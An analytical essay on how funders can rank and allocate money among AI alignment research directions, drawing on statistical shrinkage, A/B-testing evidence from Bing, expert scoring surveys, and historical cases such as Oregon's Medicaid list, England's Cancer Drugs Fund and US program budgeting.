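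The last row shows why a funder should be careful with this result. The corrected estimate is a median, and the expected value is higher because either direction might turn out to be far better than its median. The speculative direction's value is more uncertain, which raises its expected value more, so the two directions have almost the same expected value. A slightly heavier tail could put the speculative direction first again.

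The correction also requires the two variances, and Ben-Haim asks where they are supposed to come from. An internet company can estimate them from thousands of past experiments. An alignment funder could at least have several people estimate each direction independently. This would reveal some of the error, but not any mistake they all share.

How much to shrink an estimate also depends on the distribution of true values. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) explains that if the distribution is normal, the analyst should shrink every result in the same proportion. If it is heavy-tailed, the analyst should shrink small effects sharply, because they are probably luck, and leave very large ones almost alone. In simulations for *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), the standard correction based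 on a normal distribution did worse than no correction when the true effects had very heavy tails.

A funder has less reason to trust an extreme estimate of an alignment project than a very large result in an online experiment. Random errors that large almost never happen in an online experiment, but a cost-effectiveness model can be wrong by any amount. The health figures that Ord used came from the reference work *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, which rated one deworming treatment very highly. In 2011, the charity evaluator GiveWell found that five errors had made the treatment look about 100 times as cost-effective as it should have.

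### Many small tests or a few large ones?

Internet companies run A/B tests, in which they show a product change to a random sample of users. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) ask how a company should divide a limited number of users among tests of its ideas. Giving one test more users makes it more accurate but leaves fewer for the others. The company then launches every idea whose expected value after shrinkage is positive, so the value of each test is its EVSI.

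The answer depends on the tail coefficient. An earlier version of the paper, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), gives a simple argument for why. Suppose the average idea is slightly harmful, so the company launches only ideas with outstanding results. The error in a test with n users is σ/√n, where σ measures how much individual users vary. A small test will almost certainly catch any idea whose true value is more than about seven times that error. Adding up the value of all such ideas in a Pareto tail gives:

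Value of a small test ∝ n^((α − 1)/2)

If the company splits the users of one small test among four ideas, the total value changes as follows:

| α | One test with all the users | Four tests with a quarter each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The best testing strategy changes at α = 3. With heavier tails, most of the value comes from ideas so good that even a crude test reveals them, so the company should test as many ideas as it can. With thinner tails, a crude test rarely changes the company's initial view, so the company does better with fewer, larger tests.

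When effects have thin tails, a test needs a minimum number of users to be useful, but a company's existing tests may already have far more than that. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) modelled effects at Netflix with normal distributions, which have thin tails. It still concluded that, if tests cost nothing to run, Netflix should run many more of them with fewer users in each.

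*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a firm that can test an idea in up to 1,000 of its business units. Testing in all of them costs 1% of revenue. The best test uses 110 units. A conventional sample-size calculation gives 890, and the firm loses money if it tests that many.

### Evidence from Bing

Azevedo and colleagues measured the tail using tests of changes to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Their 2018 version covers 1,466 tests, averaging about 20 million users each. For the main measure, how often users found what they were looking for, the tail coefficient was 1.15, far below 3. According to *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter that quotes the later paper, the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains.

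Azevedo and colleagues estimated that a Bing test with 1 million users would have captured 75% of the value of one with 20 million. Twenty small tests would then be worth 15 times as much as one large test, if Bing had enough ideas of the same quality. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would be more realistic, and they expected it to raise the gains by about 18%.

Those extra ideas already existed. In one part of Bing, about 20% of the ideas that engineers developed failed a preliminary screening and never reached users. Preliminary analysis suggested that these were no worse than the ideas that passed. *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of a textbook on online experiments, opens with an employee's suggestion for changing how Bing displayed advertisements, which turned out to be the best revenue idea in Bing's history. Managers had given it such low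 priority that it waited for more than six months.

Bing's engineers care more about two measures of long-term use than about the short-term measures, and in the same data these two had tail coefficients of about 4. Under the paper's rule, tests of long-term effects should therefore stay large. Azevedo and colleagues caution against applying the Bing results to very different fields, such as programmes to reduce poverty.

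### Would small alignment grants reveal the winners?

Bing can measure a change in a week or two. An alignment funder has to hope that a small grant will show whether a project deserves a large one. Suppose there are 100 ideas. One of them would remove 10 basis points if somebody spent $50 million developing it, and the others are worthless. A funder with $100 million could develop two ideas chosen at random, or spend $50 million on 50 pilots and the other $50 million on whichever idea then looks best:

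| Strategy | Expected basis points removed |
|---|---|
| Develop two ideas without pilots | 0.2 |
| Run pilots that identify the winner perfectly | 5.1 |
| Run pilots in which the winner always looks good, but so do 10% of worthless ideas | 1.0 |
| Run pilots in which the winner is no more likely to look good than the rest | 0.1 |

Even fairly unreliable pilots are worth a lot if the winner usually stands out. If it doesn't, the pilots waste half the money.

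Some research directions show signs of success sooner than others. A researcher with a new way to detect planted sabotage can often show within months that it catches cases other monitors miss. A mathematician working towards a guarantee that an AI system will meet its specification might have little to show after a year, even if the approach eventually succeeds. A funder who uses early results to choose among all directions would systematically favour the first kind of work. The funder would do better to run small pilots in directions where success shows early, and to make fewer, longer commitments to theory, judging those projects by the quality of the people and the argument.

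Early results may also make the wrong project look best, because benchmark scores are surrogates. They resemble Bing's short-term measures, which showed large outliers that the long-term measures did not.

Small grants also take staff time. Bing runs its tests on an existing platform, but somebody has to investigate each grant. If a pilot needs two weeks of an investigator's time, 50 pilots need about two years. For Coefficient Giving, which says it is short of investigators, this could be a bigger obstacle than the $50 million. A funder could reduce the work by giving small grants after a brief check and saving the full investigation for the few that do well. The checks should not be too brief, though, because a grantee who can win a large grant through a lucky pilot has a reason to propose weak ideas. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) studies this kind of incentive in companies,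 where the person who decides whether to run a test is paid according to its noisy outcome.

### Cutting the lowest-ranked directions

A funder who cuts the directions at the bottom of a ranking could cut one that is better than a direction at the top. Suppose again that true values and errors both have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. One direction has an estimate 100 times the average, and another has an estimate one hundredth of the average. The estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, but there is still about a 2% chance that the second direction has the higher true value.

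That chance is too small to justify equal funding, but it might justify a cheap pilot, especially if the direction could be extremely valuable. The case for cutting a direction is stronger when no affordable pilot would reveal a success, or when the work could do serious harm. Unlike Bing, which can withdraw a bad change the next day, a funder cannot withdraw a published technique that makes dangerous AI systems easier to build.

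Heavy tails alone are not a reason to spread money widely, though they are sometimes used as one. Suppose one of ten directions removes 10 basis points per $100 million and each of the others removes 0.1. A funder that splits $100 million equally removes 1.09 basis points, the same as the average result of putting it all into one direction chosen at random. If a ranking puts the best direction first 30% of the time, funding only the top-ranked direction removes about 3.1 on average. As long as benefits are proportional to money, concentrating funds does better on average than splitting them equally whenever the ranking is better than chance. A funder might still spread its money to limit its largest regret.

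The better reasons for spreading money across directions are that the funder learns from it and that each direction eventually runs out of good researchers and projects to support. Learning matters most at the beginning, when small grants can show which ideas are exceptional. Once an idea has clearly succeeded, the funder should put much more into it, since most of the value probably lies there.

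AISI's Alignment Project made more than 60 grants of up to £1 million. To benefit from spreading its funding this way, somebody now has to compare the results and offer the best few teams far larger sums. Coefficient Giving instead bet $160 million on one team, Resolution, which was a good bet only if Coefficient Giving's staff already had strong evidence that the team was exceptional.

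## Do expert scoring surveys give a usable ranking?

A funder can avoid most of this modelling by asking experts to score many research directions on a few criteria, then combining the scores into a ranking. This takes far less time. In the British pilots, one value-of-information analysis took about six weeks of full-time work. The respondents to a 2025 survey of AI safety and security topics spent about 17 hours in total, assuming they took the ten minutes per category that the organisers expected.

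### How child health researchers score ideas

Health researchers often use a scoring method called CHNRI, after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, which developed it between 2005 and 2007. Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, describe the usual steps:

1. The organisers choose a health problem, a population and a date by which the research should pay off, usually within ten years.
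2. Researchers submit ideas, and the organisers merge duplicates until they have 200 or fewer.
3. Researchers judge each idea on five criteria: whether a study could answer the question, whether the resulting treatment would work, whether it could reach the people who need it, how much disease it would prevent, and whether it would make health more equal. Their yes-or-no answers produce a score from 0 to 100 for each criterion.
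4. Other people with a stake in the results decide how much weight each criterion gets. An idea's overall score is the weighted average.

Averaging can hide a fatal weakness. Suppose idea X scores 10 for answerability and 90 on the other four criteria, while idea Y scores 70 on all five. With equal weights, X gets 74 and Y gets 70, although hardly any expert thinks a study could answer X. But the first three criteria are steps that must all succeed. Treating those scores as rough probabilities gives:

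X: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8%

Y: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%

*Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools* (2026) reports that researchers have published more than 200 studies that use CHNRI. In the first 50 CHNRI exercises, 2,403 experts scored 4,282 ideas, an average of 48 experts per exercise. About two-thirds of these exercises changed the standard criteria, and only 13 involved outside stakeholders.

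There is much less evidence that the CHNRI method changes what gets funded. Rudan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that an effect on funders still needed to be demonstrated. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* describes one of the few evaluations since, which found high uptake for eight of the top 20 newborn health priorities set in 2014.

Even when a top-ranked question gets funded, the ranking may not be the reason. *Setting research priorities to improve global newborn health and prevent stillbirths* warns that the top scores may favour questions that researchers know best or are already studying. Such questions might have attracted funding without the ranking.

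### A survey of 105 topics

The most detailed attempt to score alignment research is *Expert Survey* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues listed 105 technical topics in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Most had written a paper that the team considered a good example of work on one of the topics. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people responded. They chose the categories that matched their expertise and made 546 assessments, about five per topic.

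Respondents said how far they agreed with two statements about each topic, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** solving the topic's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra funding over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

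O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each question and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. These topics came top, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting what new abilities larger models will have | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing whether AI could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
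| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Theoretical topics mostly scored badly, which is unsurprising when funded work has to produce results within two years. Rudan and colleagues noticed the same effect in health. Exercises with a ten-year limit tended to favour research on delivering existing treatments, while basic research did better when experts could look further ahead.

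Some topics scored well for importance but much lower for tractability:

| Topic | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the hardware and software supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Stopping models from copying themselves elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Protecting model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |

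O'Brien and colleagues suggest that much of this work needs longer and larger programmes. These topics may be more relevant than the official top five to Coefficient Giving, which can spend far more than $10 million on a single direction.

The published top 15 also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues say they required an average of at least 4 on both questions, but safety in interactions between AI agents (11th) scored 3.86 on tractability, and understanding how language models reason (12th) scored 3.50. Exactly 15 topics in the full results do meet the requirement, including communication and transparency between agents (16th) and designing AI for people with conflicting values (19th), both missing from the published list.

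The ranking does little to help a funder choose between broad directions. Control mechanisms for untrusted models ranked 15th, but interpretability has no single position, because testing interpretability methods ranked 13th and analysing a model's internal features and circuits ranked 60th.

### How much of the order is luck?

Forecasting new abilities ranked first because three people rated its importance and all of them strongly agreed that it was important. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead, the topic would have ranked sixth.

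The standard error shows how much an average might move if different experts had answered. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings. With four ratings and a standard deviation of 1, it is 1/√4 = 0.5. For a topic that scores 4.5 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, the error in the promise score is then:

√((4.25 × 0.5)² + (4.5 × 0.5)²) ≈ 3.1

If the errors in two such topics' averages are independent, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 4.4 points. First and fifteenth place are 4.25 points apart, so another sample of experts could easily have reversed them.

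A standard deviation of 1 may be too high for the top topics, because most of their ratings were 4 or 5. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in the difference falls to 2.2 points. The first-ranked topic is then probably better than the fifteenth, but the order of the topics between them is still mostly uncertain.

Topics with few ratings are also more likely to land at either extreme by luck. The top two and bottom three topics each had only three importance ratings. The sixth-placed topic, detecting hidden abilities in AI models, had 16 ratings on each question, and its raters agreed much more closely. Its promise score of 18.6 has a standard error of about 0.8, so it is a safer choice than its rank suggests.

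More ratings would fix much of this. Collecting 25 for each of the top 15 topics would take only about 12 hours of expert time, at two minutes per rating. Finding enough willing experts would be harder, since only about one in ten of those invited to the IAPS survey took part.

### Do experts favour their own field?

The respondents were likely to know the topics they rated, but they also had a reason to want those topics funded. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one topic 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign that there are plenty of good opportunities, but it could also mean that researchers favor their own work. The survey was anonymous, so they could not check whether respondents had rated their own topics higher.

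Some respondents gave their own area low scores. The three people who rated research into how training algorithms search for good solutions gave it an average of only 2 for importance. Because they chose the category themselves, their low score is more convincing than a high one would have been.

The bigger problem is that different people rated different topics. If cybersecurity experts are more cautious about what $10 million can achieve than people who design AI evaluations, cybersecurity will score lower even if the opportunities are equally good. A future survey could ask everyone to rate the same few topics, then use those ratings to adjust for people who give unusually high or low scores.

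### What does multiplying the scores mean?

The numbers 1 to 5 put the answers in order but don't measure how far apart they are. Suppose topic A scores 5 for importance and 3 for tractability, and topic B scores 4 for both. Multiplying the two scores gives A a promise score of 15 and B a score of 16, so B ranks higher. If "strongly agree" counted as 6 instead of 5, which is no less reasonable, A would rank higher, by 18 to 16, without any change in the experts' opinions.

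The statements also don't ask for the quantities a funder needs to multiply. Importance is about solving a whole problem, whereas tractability is about making measurable progress on it. Suppose that solving topic C would remove 100 basis points of risk, and $10 million would get researchers 1% of the way. Solving topic D would remove only 10 basis points, but $10 million would get them halfway. If progress brings proportional benefits:

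C: 100 × 1% = 1 basis point

D: 10 × 50% = 5 basis points

An expert could strongly agree with both statements about both topics, and so give each topic a promise score of 25, even though D is five times as good a use of the money.

The scale cannot show very large differences either. The highest possible score is only 25 times the lowest, and in the results, the top topic scored 4.6 times as much as the bottom one. An expert who thinks one project is a thousand times as valuable as another cannot express this. Experts also cannot distinguish between preventing 200 deaths and preventing extinction, because both count as severe harm.

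The lowest answer means that research would not significantly reduce the risk, not that it would cause harm. One respondent worried that forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked topic, would also help developers build more capable AI. The promise score cannot go below zero, even if that effect is larger than the benefit.

### Stretching the scale

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, tried a wider scale. Fourteen experts scored security projects for importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the answers to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in their scoring guide. A further seven experts scored the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing efforts on the same problem:

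Cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The rankings by importance and by cost-effectiveness look very different. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI scored highest for importance (46.89) but only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. A public collection of AI security resources scored highest for cost-effectiveness (2.29) but just 8.75 for importance. Hardware that keeps model weights and other data confidential while in use ranked fourth for importance but scored only 0.02 for cost-effectiveness. The IAPS respondents also considered this kind of work very important but less tractable, so the two surveys partly agree.

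The wider scale can show large differences, but it gives individual experts much more influence. If one of 14 experts changes a 4 to a 5, a project's average rises by 90/14 = 6.4 points, which is more than the 5.9 points between first and fifth place for importance. Experts could also skip projects, and each answer counts for more when fewer experts respond.

Asking for ranges instead of single scores would avoid some of these problems. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi survey of 272 experts, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Dangerous AI capabilities and false information had almost the same average severity, 3.49 and 3.44 on a scale of 1 to 5, but the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information.

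Saeri and colleagues had 34 to 163 experts rate each risk, far more than rated most topics in the IAPS survey. However, they ranked risks rather than research, and did not ask the experts which risks would be easiest to reduce.

An alignment funder could use the same technique to ask how many basis points of risk a $10 million project would remove. An expert might give project E a 90% chance of removing nothing, a 9% chance of removing 0.1 basis points and a 1% chance of removing 10. Project F might have an even chance of removing 0.1 basis points or nothing:

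E: (0.09 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 10) = 0.109 basis points

F: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 basis points

E is worth about twice as much as F on average, though F is far more likely to achieve something. Respondents asked only whether a project would make measurable progress would probably prefer F. The estimate for E depends almost entirely on the 1%, but at least other experts can see that number and dispute it.

### Comparing grants directly

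Another way to express large differences is to ask people how many times more valuable one grant is than another. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tested this in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022). Six researchers whose judgment he trusted compared nine grants four years after Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had made them.

Each researcher first used an app that compared two grants at a time. All but one then used a second method. They compared each grant with a typical one in its category, then compared those typical grants with a year's work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the true answer.

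In many cases, the same person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap, which is a bad sign for any ranking that relies on one set of questions. The researchers knew the grants fairly well and had some evidence of how they had turned out, which a funder choosing new projects would not have.

Many of the researchers thought that one grant accounted for most of the value. One researcher assigned 71% of the total value to a grant for research on the global politics of AI at the University of Oxford, more than three times the share of the next best grant. Several grants looked close to worthless, and the researchers disagreed about whether some had done harm.

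The group then talked for an hour and made new estimates, which mostly agreed in that their ranges overlapped. But wide ranges overlap easily. For the Oxford grant, one person's new range was 0.1 to 1,000, and the only values inside all six ranges were between 48 and 54. The discussion also took place about a month after the first estimates, and one of the six only read the notes.

Sempere estimated the whole experiment took 20 to 40 hours, or about 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. He thought one or two people might be enough to evaluate all of each year's grants in effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work. For important decisions, though, he recommended writing out how a grant would lead to a benefit.

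He tried this for the Oxford researchers' centre. He assumed a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that somebody would then build it in Britain, and a 90% chance that the builder would be DeepMind. In that case, the centre would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%:

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.162%, or 16.2 basis points

Sempere's own answer was 8.1 basis points, apparently because he also multiplied by the original 50%. When he used ranges instead of single numbers, he got 52 basis points. None of these figures is reliable, but a reader can find and correct a mistake in a written calculation, which isn't possible with an unexplained score of 71.

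### Is agreement a sign of accuracy?

Sempere called convergence "a weak and positive signal of accuracy". People may agree because they have shared useful information, or because the group has correctly worked out who knows most about each grant. But they may also agree to avoid an argument, or because they defer to somebody who sounds confident. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, where the organisers deliberately chose people who disagreed, eight weeks of discussion produced very little convergence. Sempere's participants were his friends and colleagues, so they may have started with similar views.

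There is good evidence that averaging several people's judgments helps. Rudan and colleagues report experiments in which group predictions beat individual ones in most cases. But averaging removes only the mistakes that people don't share. If each person's error has standard deviation σ, and a fraction ρ of its variance is common to everyone, the error in the average of n people is:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

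If six people score a research direction and their errors are independent, the error in their average score has a standard deviation of 0.41σ, where σ is the standard deviation of one person's error. If half of the error variance is shared, it is 0.76σ, and even 100 people would reduce it only to 0.71σ. The disagreement between scorers reflects only the half they don't share, so the group will look more accurate than it is.

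Alignment researchers probably share many assumptions because they read the same papers and work on the same models. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by the software company AE Studio, reports that the researchers surveyed were very good at predicting which research directions their colleagues would find promising, but generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment. So even in the researchers' own opinion, directions the field finds promising may not work.

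Sempere suggested asking a separate group to estimate the same grants without seeing the first group's answers. This would show whether the result depended on who took part. It would not reveal a mistake that both groups made, so a funder should also include some people from outside the field.

### Where scores can help a funder

Survey scores are most useful for decisions that don't depend on small differences. The top and bottom topics in the IAPS survey are 16.6 points apart, about four standard errors if the standard deviation is 1. A funder with $10 million to spend over two years could reasonably leave out the bottom topic. That gap would not justify abandoning theoretical work, because the survey asked only about quick progress.

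A funder can also use the spread of answers to decide where to investigate. Twelve people rated the importance of building AI systems with provable safety guarantees. Their ratings averaged 3.92 with a standard deviation of 1.6, so some must have given very low ratings while many others gave high ones. Analysing features and circuits, a central part of interpretability research, had an average importance of 3.43 and a standard deviation of 1.7. Interviews with a few people at each extreme might reveal a disagreement that a small study could settle, or show that the raters had different projects in mind.

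The gaps in the results are also worth checking. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 topics out of the ranking because they had two or fewer ratings on at least one question. One was testing how well AI can automate AI research, which has since become central to METR's work on Anthropic and to forecasts of when superhuman AI researchers will arrive. Respondents also proposed 16 directions that were not on the list. A missing score is not evidence of a topic's value, high or low, but it is a reason for the funder to look for proposals on that topic.

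A funder could use the survey to choose about 15 directions, including some with disputed or missing scores, and study those more carefully. At Sempere's rate, comparing them would take about 40 to 75 hours. That is little time for a programme worth tens of millions of dollars, and it would leave time to write out the calculation for the few directions where the choice is close.

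## Why have formal priority-setting schemes failed, and did the alternatives do better?

In 1990 the US state of Oregon ranked about 1,600 medical treatments by cost-effectiveness. Capping a damaged tooth ranked the same as surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, a potentially fatal condition, and officials soon dropped the formula. Critics of formal priority setting still cite the episode, and a formula for ranking alignment research could produce equally odd results. But a funder who rejects a formula still has to choose somehow, so the record of the alternatives matters too.

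### Oregon's list

In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Medicaid then refused a bone marrow transplant to Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, who died before supporters could raise the money. Legislators wanted a more defensible way to limit spending, so they decided to cover everyone below the poverty line, but only for treatments above a cut-off on a ranked list.

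Baker (1999), in *Cost-Effectiveness Articles*, explains the formula, which amounts to:

Cost per QALY = cost / [(quality of life with treatment − quality of life without it) × years the benefit lasts]

The physician David Hadorn published some of the inputs in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991):

| | Tooth cap | Surgery for ectopic pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $38 | $4,015 |
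| Gain in quality of life | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Duration | 4 years | 48 years |
| QALYs gained | 0.32 | 34 |
| Cost per QALY | $119 | $118 |

Hadorn blamed cost-effectiveness analysis itself. People feel a duty to save an identifiable person from death even when the money would do more good elsewhere. The ethicist Albert Jonsen had named this duty the rule of rescue. Cost-effectiveness analysis ignores it, so Hadorn thought the method was bound to produce rankings the public would reject.

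David Eddy, another physician, put much of the blame on how Oregon had applied the method. He also thought critics were ignoring costs, since the price of one operation would pay for capping 105 teeth. But he did not dismiss Hadorn's point. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter replying to Eddy, lists the lack of a rule of rescue among the causes he identified, along with wrong cost data and vague descriptions of health states.

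Poor data can explain the tooth example without appeal to a duty to rescue. The formula credits a tooth cap with a 0.08 gain in quality of life for four years, which is 0.32 QALYs, or almost four months of healthy life. For that to be right, a patient would have to be willing to die almost four months sooner to avoid four years with a damaged tooth. If the gain were 0.01, the cap would cost about $950 per QALY and rank well below the surgery.

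The Californian scale from which Oregon adapted its health states shows how such an error could easily happen. One item covers toothache, missing teeth, a runny nose and any trouble hearing, all with the same loss of 0.17. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, reproduces the scale.

The rest of the list was no better. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared Oregon's rankings with published cost-effectiveness estimates. The 1990 list was supposed to reflect cost-effectiveness, but its correlation with those estimates was −0.08, or almost none. After officials rebuilt the list, largely by judgment, the correlation rose to 0.39, then fell to about 0.25 in the next two versions. The 1990 list was therefore a poor test of whether the public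 would accept a sound cost-effectiveness ranking.

Better data would not have removed the conflict entirely. Even at 0.01, about 850 tooth caps would count as much as one life-saving operation, and some people would reject any such exchange. NICE says that it cannot apply the rule of rescue, but Charlton (2021), in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, points out that NICE was accepting £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for drugs for very rare diseases, compared with its normal limit of £20,000 to £30,000. It had recommended all 13 of the drugs it had appraised under its rules for very rare diseases.

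Oregon's Health Services Commission, which was in charge of the list, instead concluded that the formula could measure the cost of fixing a condition but not the importance of treating it, according to DiPrete and Coffman's *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*. This conclusion is hard to accept, because the QALY gain is supposed to measure that importance. If trivial conditions kept ranking near the top, the commission either had the wrong weights or cared about something besides health gains.

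The commission sorted treatments into 17 categories, starting with those that prevent death and lead to full recovery, and then moved individual treatments by hand. The federal government objected that the public survey might be biased against disabled people, so the commission had to remove the survey results. State of Oregon's *Prioritization methodology* reports that officials adjusted more than 70% of the lines by hand under the 17-category approach, but fewer than 5% under a later scoring method. This drop makes the later method look more objective than it is, because much of the commission's judgment is already in the category weights that multiply each score, as with the relevance weights in QARYs. The category weights range from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for "inconsequential care".

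The list did not save much money either. Oregon excluded few valuable treatments, and The Incidental Economist's *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb* puts the saving at 2%. It argues that cost-effectiveness should be one consideration among several, which is roughly how Oregon ended up using it.

An absurd ranking is a useful warning to a research funder that an input is wrong. The funder should find that input and correct it everywhere it appears, because moving only the embarrassing item leaves the same error in the ranking of other items, where it is harder to notice.

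### England's Cancer Drugs Fund

In England, politicians bypassed a formal scheme that was still running. In 2010 a new government set up the Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for drugs that patients could not routinely get on the NHS, including some that NICE had refused. Ministers wanted patients to have the drugs their doctors thought would help. They had some reason for concern, since the UK was using new cancer drugs at about 45% of the average rate in similar countries.

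According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Cancer Drugs Fund* (2015), the Fund cost £968 million up to March 2015 and approved drugs for 74,380 patients. In its last two years, 51% of patients received drugs that NICE had appraised and not recommended. Spending reached £416 million in 2014–15, 48% over budget, so the NHS postponed some primary care spending.

The outcomes for those patients are unknown. The government recognised from the start that it needed outcome data, but hospitals did not have to submit any until April 2014, and 93% of the next year's records had no outcome summary.

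Researchers therefore had to estimate the benefit from trials. Claxton's team suggested that the Fund produced about 3,000 QALYs in 2013–14, or about £77,000 per QALY, assuming that the drugs extended life by three months on average. The same money could have produced five times as much health elsewhere in the NHS. In *A Tale of Two Thresholds*, Leigh and Granby made a less pessimistic estimate of 4,677 QALYs gained, compared with a potential 13,485.

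Aggarwal, Fojo and colleagues examined the evidence for the 47 uses of drugs that the Fund covered in January 2015 (*Do patient access schemes for high-cost cancer drugs deliver value to society?*, 2017). Trials had found a statistically significant survival improvement for only 18 of them, with a median gain of 3.1 months. Some of the other 29 may still have helped, since patients in a trial's control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer progresses, which can hide a survival benefit. But the Fund removed 13 uses of its most popular drugs for lack of evidence of benefit, even though the evidence had not changed since it approved them.

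Even if cancer patients' health gains counted double, the NHS could have produced much more benefit with the money. Doubling would bring the total to 6,000 QALYs on Claxton's estimate and about 9,400 on Leigh and Granby's. Defenders could say that NICE's formula undervalued these gains, which the government had assumed the public might value up to twice as much as other people's. However, *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?*, a systematic review, found no consistent support for this assumption when studies asked people to make the trade-off directly.

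Another defence is that the Fund helped people with rare cancers, whose drugs NICE often did not appraise. Most of the drug uses the Fund covered were for less common cancers, but 59% of its patients had colorectal, prostate or breast cancer.

*Did It Matter That the Cancer Drugs Fund Was Not NICE?* finds no reason to think that the Fund's opportunity costs were well evidenced or resulted from legitimate deliberation. In 2016 the government put NICE in charge of the decisions and turned the Fund into the managed access scheme that later paid for olaratumab.

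An alignment funder might similarly set money aside for a favourite direction that does badly in its ranking. This could be reasonable if the ranking leaves something out. But the funder should name the projects that will lose money and start collecting results before the first payment.

### Program budgeting in Washington

The US government once tried to apply formal analysis to almost everything it did, through the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS). PPBS began in the Defense Department under Robert McNamara, and in August 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told most civilian agencies to adopt it. Agencies had to group their spending by objective, compare ways of meeting each objective, and project costs and results several years ahead. In 1971 the Office of Management and Budget stopped requiring them to submit this material with their budgets.

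One of the more ambitious studies came from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Robert Grosse, who oversaw the work, described it in *Problems of Resource Allocation in Health* (1969). His team estimated how much it would cost to prevent one death:

| Programme | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|
| Campaign to promote seat belts | $87 |
| Cervical cancer programme | $3,470 |
| Colorectal cancer programme | About $43,000 |

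The seat-belt figure depended on people responding to the campaign. In 1974 Leon Robertson and colleagues published a controlled trial in which some households saw television advertisements for seat belts over nine months and others did not. The advertisements had no effect on seat-belt use. The trial tested a different campaign, but it suggests that the seat-belt programme ranked first partly because of an optimistic guess about the response.

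In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that PPBS was impossible to carry out because nobody knew how to do program budgeting across a whole government. He said agencies were producing huge amounts of paper with little effect on decisions. Officials often wrote the required memoranda to justify choices they had already made. Wildavsky supported policy analysis, but wanted small teams to study a few important questions that somebody in power wanted answered.

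Others blamed the way the government introduced PPBS. Allen Schick's *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973) argues that it never became part of agencies' budgeting routines. Analysts worked separately from budget officials, and Congress kept voting money under the old headings. Charles Schultze, Johnson's budget director, had hoped that analysis would bring an advocate for efficiency into budget discussions, but he had never expected it to replace politics.

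The Pentagon is the best example for defenders of formal priority-setting. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith describe how McNamara's analysts, studying the size of the nuclear force, estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would destroy 76% of its industry and 800 would destroy 77%. The calculation did not need to be precise to show that the second 400 added little to that kind of damage. McNamara also wanted the analysis and had the authority to act on it, unlike the heads of many civilian agencies.

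The Defense Department kept a version of the system for decades after the civilian agencies gave it up. This is some evidence that the system can work, although a bureaucracy can keep a procedure for reasons other than its results.

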